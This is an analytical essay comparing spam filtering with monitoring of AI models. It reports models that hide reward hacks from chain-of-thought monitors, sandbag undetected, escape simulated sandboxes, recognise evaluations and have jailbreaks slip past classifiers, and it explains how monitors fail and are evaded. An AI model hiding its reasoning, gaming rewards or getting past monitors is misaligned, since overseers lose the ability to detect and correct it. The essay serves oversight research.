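The version without the limit did better on OpenAI's score, g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36. But g-mean² doesn't reflect how rare cheating is. If 1% of runs involved cheating, about 97% of flags from the version without the limit would be false alarms, compared with about 91% for the version with both safeguards. The version with both safeguards also solved more tasks honestly. But the safeguards repaired only part of the damage, since that version still missed more than 60% of the cheating.

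Longer reasoning alone does not explain the improvement. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for every token in its chain of thought, its reasoning was about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

In another test, the researchers first trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning, as developers often do to save money. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easy it was to understand, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. Shortening reduced the score only slightly, and the new training recovered part of the loss while keeping most of the savings:

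| Test problems | Original score | After shortening | Loss recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The paper's claim that its method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates the results in the last two rows. The model had trained on GPQA questions, so the smaller gains elsewhere suggest that the repair only partly carries over to other kinds of problems. High ratings for completeness and clarity also don't prove that a monitor would catch more misbehaviour.

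The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of safety tests, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict, both for monitors reading the chain of thought and for probes reading the model's activations. The models' answers also depended more on their written reasoning. This last result is the most relevant to models like GPT-6 Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, but the researchers have yet to show that the method works on a model that can do that much reasoning silently.

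## Reasoning monitors in real training and use

The Qwen experiments showed that developers can restore some of a model's monitorability through training. Developers can also damage it accidentally. In October 2026, Google described a case from its own training.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

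Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the chain of thought | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the chain of thought didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better, when it was probably cheating more. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would fall only from 89 to 80. The model would still have discussed most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the obvious terms.

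Google has good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Baker and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose in 2025, so the result was unsurprising. But the case shows that it can also happen by mistake at a company that knows about the danger and tries to avoid it.

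The case can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, because Google analysed only one small run, which was not part of any production model. The figures also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Training may have favoured chains of thought with fewer of the penalised words regardless of what the model had learned about the grader, with the same result for a monitor.

Google could measure the damage because it had a way to recognise hacks from the solutions themselves. Without one, it would have seen only the drop in suspicious language. Developers can also miss a loss of monitorability because nobody has tested for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but that OpenAI's test of this ability didn't exist when Google released the model. Anthropic may have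 made a similar mistake. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's because Anthropic accidentally trained on their chains of thought.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than other developers about how it monitors its own agents. In March 2026 it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, at the highest level of reasoning effort, to review the work of its internal coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs. It had raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests.

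That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, but we can learn little from that rate about how much the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other cases. Employees tend to notice conspicuous problems, though, so this is an easy test. An act of sabotage that the monitor misses may never be noticed, unlike missed spam, which the recipient can see.

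OpenAI greatly extended the system during 2026, partly because an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that monitors now cover all internal use of Astra where the model can use tools, and read the full record of each run, including the chain of thought. An alert can page a staff member, who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any internal work that didn't meet the new requirements until it did. Each Astra-based model also has to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, and at first only some staff can.

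OpenAI added a similar system for customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". By late October, it was also monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. This matters because a model can misbehave during training or testing, before deployment.

The stages described in the first section, from activation probes to human review, determine which of these runs a person sees. OpenAI checks the system using recordings of past incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and people who try to defeat it.

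*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several gaps in the system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI has told METR that it has fixed every gap that affects its production safeguards. METR has not checked the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), and its review did not cover the expanded system.

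The two researchers had access to OpenAI's code, its monitors' prompts and about a dozen of its staff, and gave the company a 61-page report. Few outsiders have examined a working monitor this closely. The public still has to rely largely on the developer for evidence of how well the current version works.

OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. In September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. Such reports show what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody knows how many other cases there were.

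### Fewer flags from a model that reveals less

Astra's system card describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what its developers intend.

The same card reports that Astra is harder to monitor, so the drop in flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of them. Astra would get 45 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 90%, but also if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 45%.

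OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, including tests of whether Astra respects security limits. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a model is not proven reliable just because no failures were observed, and that readers should also consider the limits of monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline in monitorability invalidates some of OpenAI's main evidence for Astra's alignment, though not the evidence from the model's actions.

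How much of a problem this is depends on what the monitor reads. OpenAI tested three kinds:

| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Result with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | The reasoning | Astra can sometimes evade it |
| Actions only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Works better than with earlier models |
| Full context | All of the above | Still works reliably in practice, according to an OpenAI researcher |

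The researcher is Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper that argued for monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI uses monitors that see the full context in production, so the weakness of monitors that read only the reasoning does not translate directly into missed sabotage. Seeing the model's actions helps less with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model sandbagging covertly.

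Astra also has much more control over its reasoning than earlier models. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra seems able to use this control to make its reasoning harder to monitor, but not easier. Monitors caught less of its hacking when OpenAI asked for less monitorable reasoning than when it asked for more monitorable reasoning, but the latter request did not raise the catch rate above its usual level.

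OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks that it could not do without writing out its reasoning, and a full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in ordinary text about something else. It infers that the danger may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need little or no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference. People planning a revolution could still use a notebook they knew the police would read, as long as they wrote down only innocent things such as train times. A model could likewise use its chain of thought for the harmless parts of a plan and work out the incriminating part without writing it down. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the forbidden task in that test was the part that needed written reasoning. A monitor that also sees the model's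 actions might still catch such a plan when the model carries it out.

### What developers say about the trend

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. In the system card, the company expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

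Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". About a day before OpenAI announced Astra's release, according to The Stack, he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. These statements carry some weight because they run against OpenAI's commercial interest and because OpenAI depends heavily on this kind of monitoring.

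Outside researchers quickly blamed Astra's looped architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports fears that the design could hasten the day when people can no longer monitor how agents reason. OpenAI told Axios that Astra's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). It acknowledged that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but said this was unintentional.

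UK AISI independently confirmed that Astra was more opaque than its predecessor, but it had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also warned that the model might have seen some of the mathematics problems during training. Its results support OpenAI's statement about the trend but can't show how often Astra would get past a monitor in use.

### Models that write about being watched

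Models sometimes write in their chains of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them. OpenAI calls this verbalised metagaming, and uses the term oversight gaming when a model then acts on these thoughts in a way that makes an evaluation misleading. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and carries on as usual is only metagaming, but if it behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, it is also gaming oversight.

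The distinction matters for monitors because the first kind of remark is harmless in itself and may even be useful, since developers can learn from it that a test result might not reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. But the measure counts only thoughts that the model writes down, as OpenAI stressed when it revised this part of the card. A fall in such remarks could mean that the model thinks less about graders, or that it thinks about them as much as before but doesn't write those thoughts down.

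Astra's behaviour suggests this is a real problem. It wrote less when told about a monitor, and this effect was stronger when it was doing something it should not. In some cases it tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do. *Astra is hard to monitor* interprets this as a sign that the model can tell which of its actions people would object to. It also predicts that later models will assume someone is always reading, since their training data will include many discussions of monitoring. OpenAI could then learn little by comparing runs with and without a warning.

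### What experts expected before Astra

UK AISI had already collected predictions of this kind in *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They considered five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest about itself.

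They identified more than twenty ways in which these sources could become less useful. They rated how likely each was to happen before AI fully automates AI research, and how much damage it would do. A rating of "likely" meant a probability of 55% to 75%. Although any one of these developments is uncertain, they concluded that oversight will probably get worse unless developers act.

The chain of thought was both the most informative source and one under significant pressure. The alternatives had problems of their own:

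- Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, but works best when a harmful action is obviously harmful.
- Models that recognise tests and change their behaviour already threaten the validity of some alignment audits.
- Future systems may store memories as vectors, or lists of numbers, where current ones use text that a monitor can read.
- Developers have begun to use simple activation probes in some products, but more advanced ways to examine a network's internals are not ready to replace the chain of thought.
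- Training models to be honest about their own behaviour is promising, but it may not carry over from training to real use.

The experts disagreed about some of the most important questions, including whether architectures that reason without writing will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether it means much when a model misbehaves in a honeypot, a test that gives it an apparent chance to do so.

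Interviews can show what informed people expect, but not whether they are right. Many of the experts also work on these problems and have reasons to take them seriously. Still, the report came out about four months before Astra, whose lower monitorability was the kind of decline it had warned about. In an online post about the report, Taylor (2026) was personally less gloomy about the present, calling current oversight "pretty decent" but possibly on "easy-mode" compared with what is to come. Taylor added that flaws are hardest to catch when the model is unaware of them, since it then has nothing to reveal in its reasoning.

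### Anthropic's classifiers

The AI monitors now in use that most resemble spam filters check users' requests and the model's replies, and block exchanges that could help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. They do not look for misbehaviour by the model. People try to get past them by rewording requests, much as spammers reword advertisements.

Anthropic described its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and began using such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules for what kinds of content to allow and block. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

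This design makes retraining much easier than it was for email filters. When Anthropic learns of a new kind of attack, it can change the rules or the examples and generate new training data, without waiting for people to label thousands of real messages. The design also avoids the kind of poisoning that affected Gmail, because the labels do not come from users' votes. However, someone still has to notice the new attack first, as with a spam filter.

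Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In automated tests, a more practical version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

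The practical version did less well when Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants could see at once whether an attempt had worked, so they had the same kind of feedback that made attacks on spam filters effective.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an output classifier that reads each reply together with the rest of the conversation. The older one classified replies in isolation, and some harmful replies look innocent without the question. To save money, Anthropic screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. It also combines classifiers that read the text with probes that read the model's activations, a combination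 that the evidence from spam filtering favours.

The cascade and probes made the system about 40 times cheaper to run than using the new conversation-reading classifier on everything. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 refusals in a million conversations, some of them justified, compared with about 3,800 additional refusals under the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of further testing, people found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

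Other developers have adopted similar layers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, puts classifiers around the models, and later searches its records for abuse that got through. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect attempts to use it for cyberattacks.

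## How far the comparison holds, and what it predicts

People reword their requests to get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the history of spam applies to those classifiers almost directly. But a reasoning monitor mainly has to catch the model whose reasoning it reads. A model differs from a spammer in why its behaviour changes, how much it can learn about the monitor and what it has to leave visible, so some lessons from email apply better than others.

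### Adaptation without intent

Spammers notice when blocked mail earns them nothing, so they try different messages and keep what works. A model in training can change without noticing anything, because reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Whatever tends to accompany those outputs also becomes more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

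ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

T is the average level of some trait in the model's outputs, s is the amount of the trait in one output, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The last term is zero for any trait that a reader can score from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same score.

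Suppose a model cheats on every task and fails to mention it in 20% of its chains of thought. A training step multiplies the probability of these silent runs by 1.4. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the step multiplies the probability of the other runs by 0.9. The silent share rises to 0.20 × 1.4, or 28%, and this requires no intent to hide anything. The rise of 0.08 equals the covariance between whether a run is silent and the factor that multiplies its probability.

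Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward never depended on the trait, but the trait spread when it was positively correlated with response quality and declined when the correlation was negative. Training could not create the trait if no response had it at the start. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely matched the measured changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

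Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The ability to work out what a grader rewards is useful in every task, unlike a trick that exploits only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. If a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, working out what the monitor flags could become one of these general strategies.

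Training can therefore produce evasion like a spammer's without intent. But while a spammer always gains from getting past the filter, training reinforces hidden misbehaviour only if hiding it goes along with higher reward, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that rewarding answers that a computer can check sometimes made reasoning easier to monitor.

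The evidence that models come to care about reward itself is mixed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code, but describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the training run sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning won't always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

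### Feedback, numbers and labels

A model that trains against a monitor gets more feedback than almost any spammer. Each of Soubki and colleagues' small training runs produced 12,800 graded responses, from 100 updates with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. If a monitor had graded them, the model would have received more verdicts than Graham-Cumming could get from the 10,000 test messages he sent to find one POPFile user's good words. He also learned almost nothing from the messages the filter blocked, while reinforcement learning can use both good and bad grades.

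Once the model is in use, it may get much less feedback than a spammer does. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can't compare verdicts from different sessions, and it may never find out that a monitor flagged it. It does learn something within a session if the system blocks an action and lets the model try again. Later models can also learn from published descriptions of monitoring in their training data, much as spammers could look up SpamAssassin's rules.

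Spam came from many independent senders with different skills and software, which is one reason the average message changed slowly even when the best spammers reacted within days. A developer, by contrast, may run one model in millions of sessions. If the monitor misreads that model's reasoning, it will misread every copy, and a single release can introduce the problem. GPT-6 Astra's jump in unwritten mathematics, for example, came with one new model. Archives of spam are therefore a poor guide to how fast monitorability will change. But a developer can examine its model before release, which no email provider could do with spammers.

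Email operators also had a steady supply of fresh examples, because recipients saw the spam that got through and some reported it. Sabotage that a monitor misses may have no witness, so developers have to rely heavily on staged attacks. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) warns that these can put artificial features into transcripts and leave out important features of real incidents. A monitor tuned on such transcripts could get better at recognising staged attacks without getting much better at catching real ones.

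The two differ even more in how much harm a miss can do. UK AISI mentions critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research as settings where agents may work. People could call spam filters a success while hundreds of millions of unwanted messages a day still got through, but that standard would be too low for monitoring an agent with access to a power grid.

### When the target is rare

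Suppose a classifier catches 95% of bad items and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on a million emails, half of them spam, and on a million agent sessions, 100 of them harmful.

| | Emails | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 500,000 | 100 |
| Bad items caught | 475,000 | 95 |
| Bad items missed | 25,000 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.0% | 0.9% |

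The email operator can send almost everything the filter flags to the spam folder. Some estimates put spam at 90% of all email by 2007, according to a history of the spam arms race on the news site 150sec, and at that level even more of the flags would have been right. But about 99 of every 100 flags on the agents' sessions are wrong. For half its flags to be right while it still catches 95 harmful sessions, the monitor would need a false alarm rate below 0.01%.

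Checking each flag with a second monitor helps a lot if the two make different mistakes. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. But if it repeated 60% of the first monitor's false alarms, about 6,000 false alarms would remain, and people would still have to read more than 60 transcripts for each real case.

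The rarity of real cases matters less if the aim is to discover a problem with the model. A filter has to stop each spam message separately, while one harmful session can reveal a tendency that every copy of the model shares. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen flagged transcripts has about a 61% chance of seeing at least one of the 95 real cases, and about a 94% chance after reading 300. The reader still has to recognise the case, and the harm may already have happened by then.

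### What has to stay visible

Spammers could disguise a message only so far, because the recipient still had to be able to read the offer. Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring depends on a similar limit, because a model that uses its chain of thought as working memory has to leave its reasoning in the text. The limit on spammers hardly changed in twenty years, because customers didn't get better at reading garbled advertisements, but the limit on models loosens with each generation that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

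A classifier that reads only text can't detect unwritten reasoning, just as it couldn't detect the sales pitch in image spam. But a spam image was still part of the message, and developers learned to recognise suspicious images without reading the words in them. The nearest equivalent for a model is to examine its activations, which the developer can record but can't yet read reliably. Unwritten reasoning also doesn't have to stay readable to anyone, whereas image spam had to stay readable to the people who received it.

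The model still has to act. In one of UK AISI's tests, agents tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

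The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. A long, complicated attack seems to give a monitor more to find, just as a long advertisement gives a spam filter more words to score. The monitor has very little to find when a harmful act takes only one ordinary-looking command.

### Five forecasts

The table gives five forecasts for the period to the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements.

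| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests will overstate how well monitors resist prepared attacks | 95% | In most published reviews, testers who spend months adapting to a monitor can't even double its miss rate |
| Monitors will get worse faster where their verdicts affect training or reach attackers | 90% | Matched training runs with and without the verdicts in the reward lose monitorability equally fast |
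| Suspicious wording will stop being reliable before evidence that is costly to change | 75% | Over several model generations, monitors that read only actions lose more accuracy than monitors that read only reasoning |
| Crude, openly discussed misbehaviour will continue alongside better-hidden kinds | 65% | For a year, audits that don't use the chain of thought keep finding misbehaviour in new models, but the models never discuss it openly |
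| Narrowly targeted poisoning will be harder to notice than poisoning that does general damage | 85% | In blind trials, routine checks find both kinds equally often |

There is a strong case against trusting fixed tests of either spam filters or AI monitors. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter missed less ordinary spam than naive Bayes but could be defeated with fewer added words. In the UK AISI study *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a monitor's miss rate rose to 23%. According to Faisal, it was a retired monitor built on GPT-5.4, and it read the actions and reasoning of an agent that had a secret harmful task alongside its ordinary cloud-computing work. The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of standard attacks. The researchers then spent several weeks looking for stronger attacks without success before they found three separate ways past it, and they would have reported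 a nearly perfect monitor if they had given up a little earlier.

Tests of models also have a weakness that tests of spam filters don't, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently, while a spam message stays the same whether or not someone is testing the filter. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

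The forecast about feedback has similar support. In Sultana and colleagues' experiments, rewording rarely fooled the filters until the attacker received the filters' verdicts. Baker and colleagues' model and Google's model both mentioned their cheating less when training penalised what they wrote in their reasoning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model practise against a monitor that screens training data, and the model got harmful data through after enough attempts.

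This forecast compares monitors with feedback to monitors without it, and both may get worse. OpenAI reports that Astra became harder to monitor even though training put no direct pressure on its chain of thought. If greater capability is the main cause, withholding verdicts will slow the decline but won't prevent it.

The comparison is less certain for wording. Spammers could change their words far more easily than their payment accounts. Google's accidental penalty removed most of the hacking-related terms from a model's reasoning without stopping the hacks. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade a monitor that read only its reasoning, while a monitor that read only actions worked better than it had with earlier models. In UK AISI's sandbox, however, recent models got past an action-only monitor far more often than earlier ones did. Actions may be hard to change only when the model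 has few ways to do the harmful task.

The forecast that old tactics will persist is the least certain, because the reason they persisted in email may not apply to AI models. Spam that even old filters could catch persisted for years, probably because some senders kept using old software. Copies of a model don't have separate habits as senders do. However, developers and customers keep using older models, and training suppresses a behaviour only as far as doing so increases the reward. After Google's penalty, the model still mentioned most of its hacks. Developers who replace an old monitor should therefore keep its tests, or they may lose the ability to catch misbehaviour that has become rare but hasn't disappeared.

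Targeted poisoning was hard to notice in email because it barely affected the averages that operators watched. Even RONI, which tests each training message for harmful effects, couldn't tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result in language models. After the poisoned stage of training, the planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no further poisoning, then raised this to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. A developer who tested only before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the planted behaviour.

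The language models that Zhang used as auditors reached a precision of only 4.5%, or about 21 false alarms for every correct flag. However, Zhang poisoned the monitored model, not the monitor. Nobody has published good evidence of targeted poisoning against a monitor in use or a real spam filter. The lack of evidence could mean that such attacks are rare or that they succeed without being noticed.

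### Which defences carry over

Adding a second language model is the easiest email defence to copy, but by itself it is one of the weaker ones. Leading models are trained on much of the same web text, so they are likely to misjudge some of the same transcripts. In email, messages that got past one classifier usually got past a different one too. Before relying on a second monitor, developers should measure how often it catches what the first one misses.

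An ensemble is much more useful if its members use different evidence. SpamAssassin withstood reworded spam because it also checked links, and activation probes or records of network traffic could give a monitor similar protection. A network log records which servers an agent contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring by language models as working alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

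The comparison holds well for retraining the monitor, and Anthropic's classifiers show that retraining can be easier than it was with email. Developers should keep some known cases out of the training data to check whether the retraining worked.

Training the monitored model on the monitor's verdicts, by contrast, is like paying spammers for every message that gets past the filter. After the Qwen model was trained this way, the monitor missed nearly all of its cheating. Developers who find a problem can often fix its cause, such as a flawed grader, without using the monitor's verdict as a reward.

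Leaving the monitor's verdicts out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure towards evasion. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it also favours versions whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Price's equation applies to this choice as it does to a training step, although choosing among five versions exerts far less pressure than grading thousands of responses. A developer could limit the problem by keeping one monitor out of both training and release decisions and using it only to measure what the others miss.

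Evidence from actions is the best substitute for evidence from the network and the payment system, but its value depends on the task. A model has to issue some command to delete a company's backups, but it may leave no action to detect if it deliberately gives a poor answer. Developers can make misbehaviour harder by limiting what an agent is allowed to do, so that a harmful task takes more steps or needs someone else's permission. Like complaints to spammers' banks, these limits work without a better classifier.

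Hiding a monitor's verdicts from a model in training should work better than hiding a filter's verdicts from spammers did. Hotmail couldn't stop a spammer from opening an account and checking which messages arrived, but a developer decides what goes into the reward and can leave the monitor's verdicts out.

Hiding the verdicts offers less protection once a model is in use. Blocking an action reveals the verdict, and models can guess that they are being monitored. Astra wrote less when it knew about a monitor, even without seeing a verdict. Hiding verdicts also keeps outside reviewers from judging the monitor. METR and Redwood Research found the gaps in OpenAI's system because the company gave them access. Developers can share verdicts with reviewers while keeping them out of the model's reward and, as far as possible, its training data.

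Screening the training data for poison is the hardest defence to transfer. RONI requires an operator to train a trial filter for each new message, which 150sec describes as prohibitive at scale. Training a trial language model for each new document would take far more computation. A monitor that works from written instructions avoids some of the risk because it needs no special training data, but it is still exposed to any poison in the underlying model's training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment suggests that having a language model screen each document isn't enough either.

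### Why the comparison might mislead

Spammers try to get past filters, but there is little evidence that models in ordinary use aim to evade monitors. Most of the known cases of evasion come from tests in which researchers told the models to do it. If other models seek reward as little as Olmo 3 seems to, the history of spam may lead developers to prepare for deliberate evasion that models don't attempt.

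Developers also have powers over a model that no email provider had over spammers. They choose how to train it, can stop it mid-task and can question it afterwards. Anwar and colleagues, for example, trained a model to write more informative reasoning. The monitors are also better than spam filters. A capable language model can usually tell a joke about sabotage from a plan, which a filter that adds up word scores can't do.

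The history supports more than one prediction. A critic could point out that the laboratory attacks of 2004 and 2005 looked devastating, yet a few years later most people with a good filter rarely worried about spam. Someone who relied only on those experiments would have been too pessimistic about email, and might now be too pessimistic about monitors for the same reason.

The first of these objections is correct about motives, but the forecasts about tests and feedback require only that outputs vary and that some process favours the ones a classifier misses. That process was spammers' pursuit of sales in email, and a misplaced penalty in Google's training run. The forecast that old tactics will persist deserves less confidence because it depends much more on having many independent attackers.

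Developers' control over training is an advantage that could make the outcome better than the forecasts suggest, but nobody has yet shown that Anwar and colleagues' method works on a model like Astra. Google controlled its training run and still penalised the chain of thought by mistake. Sultana and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o also showed that better understanding doesn't make a classifier immune to feedback.

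Email's recovery from spam is the hardest part of the history to apply to monitors. Spammers had to send millions of messages to make a profit, which exposed their servers and gave operators plenty of examples to learn from. Filters could also fail for a week without doing much lasting harm. If a model causes serious damage in one session, its developers will have few examples to learn from and no time to fix the monitor before the harm is done. The record of spam filters is therefore better evidence of how monitors will fail than of how quickly developers can repair them.
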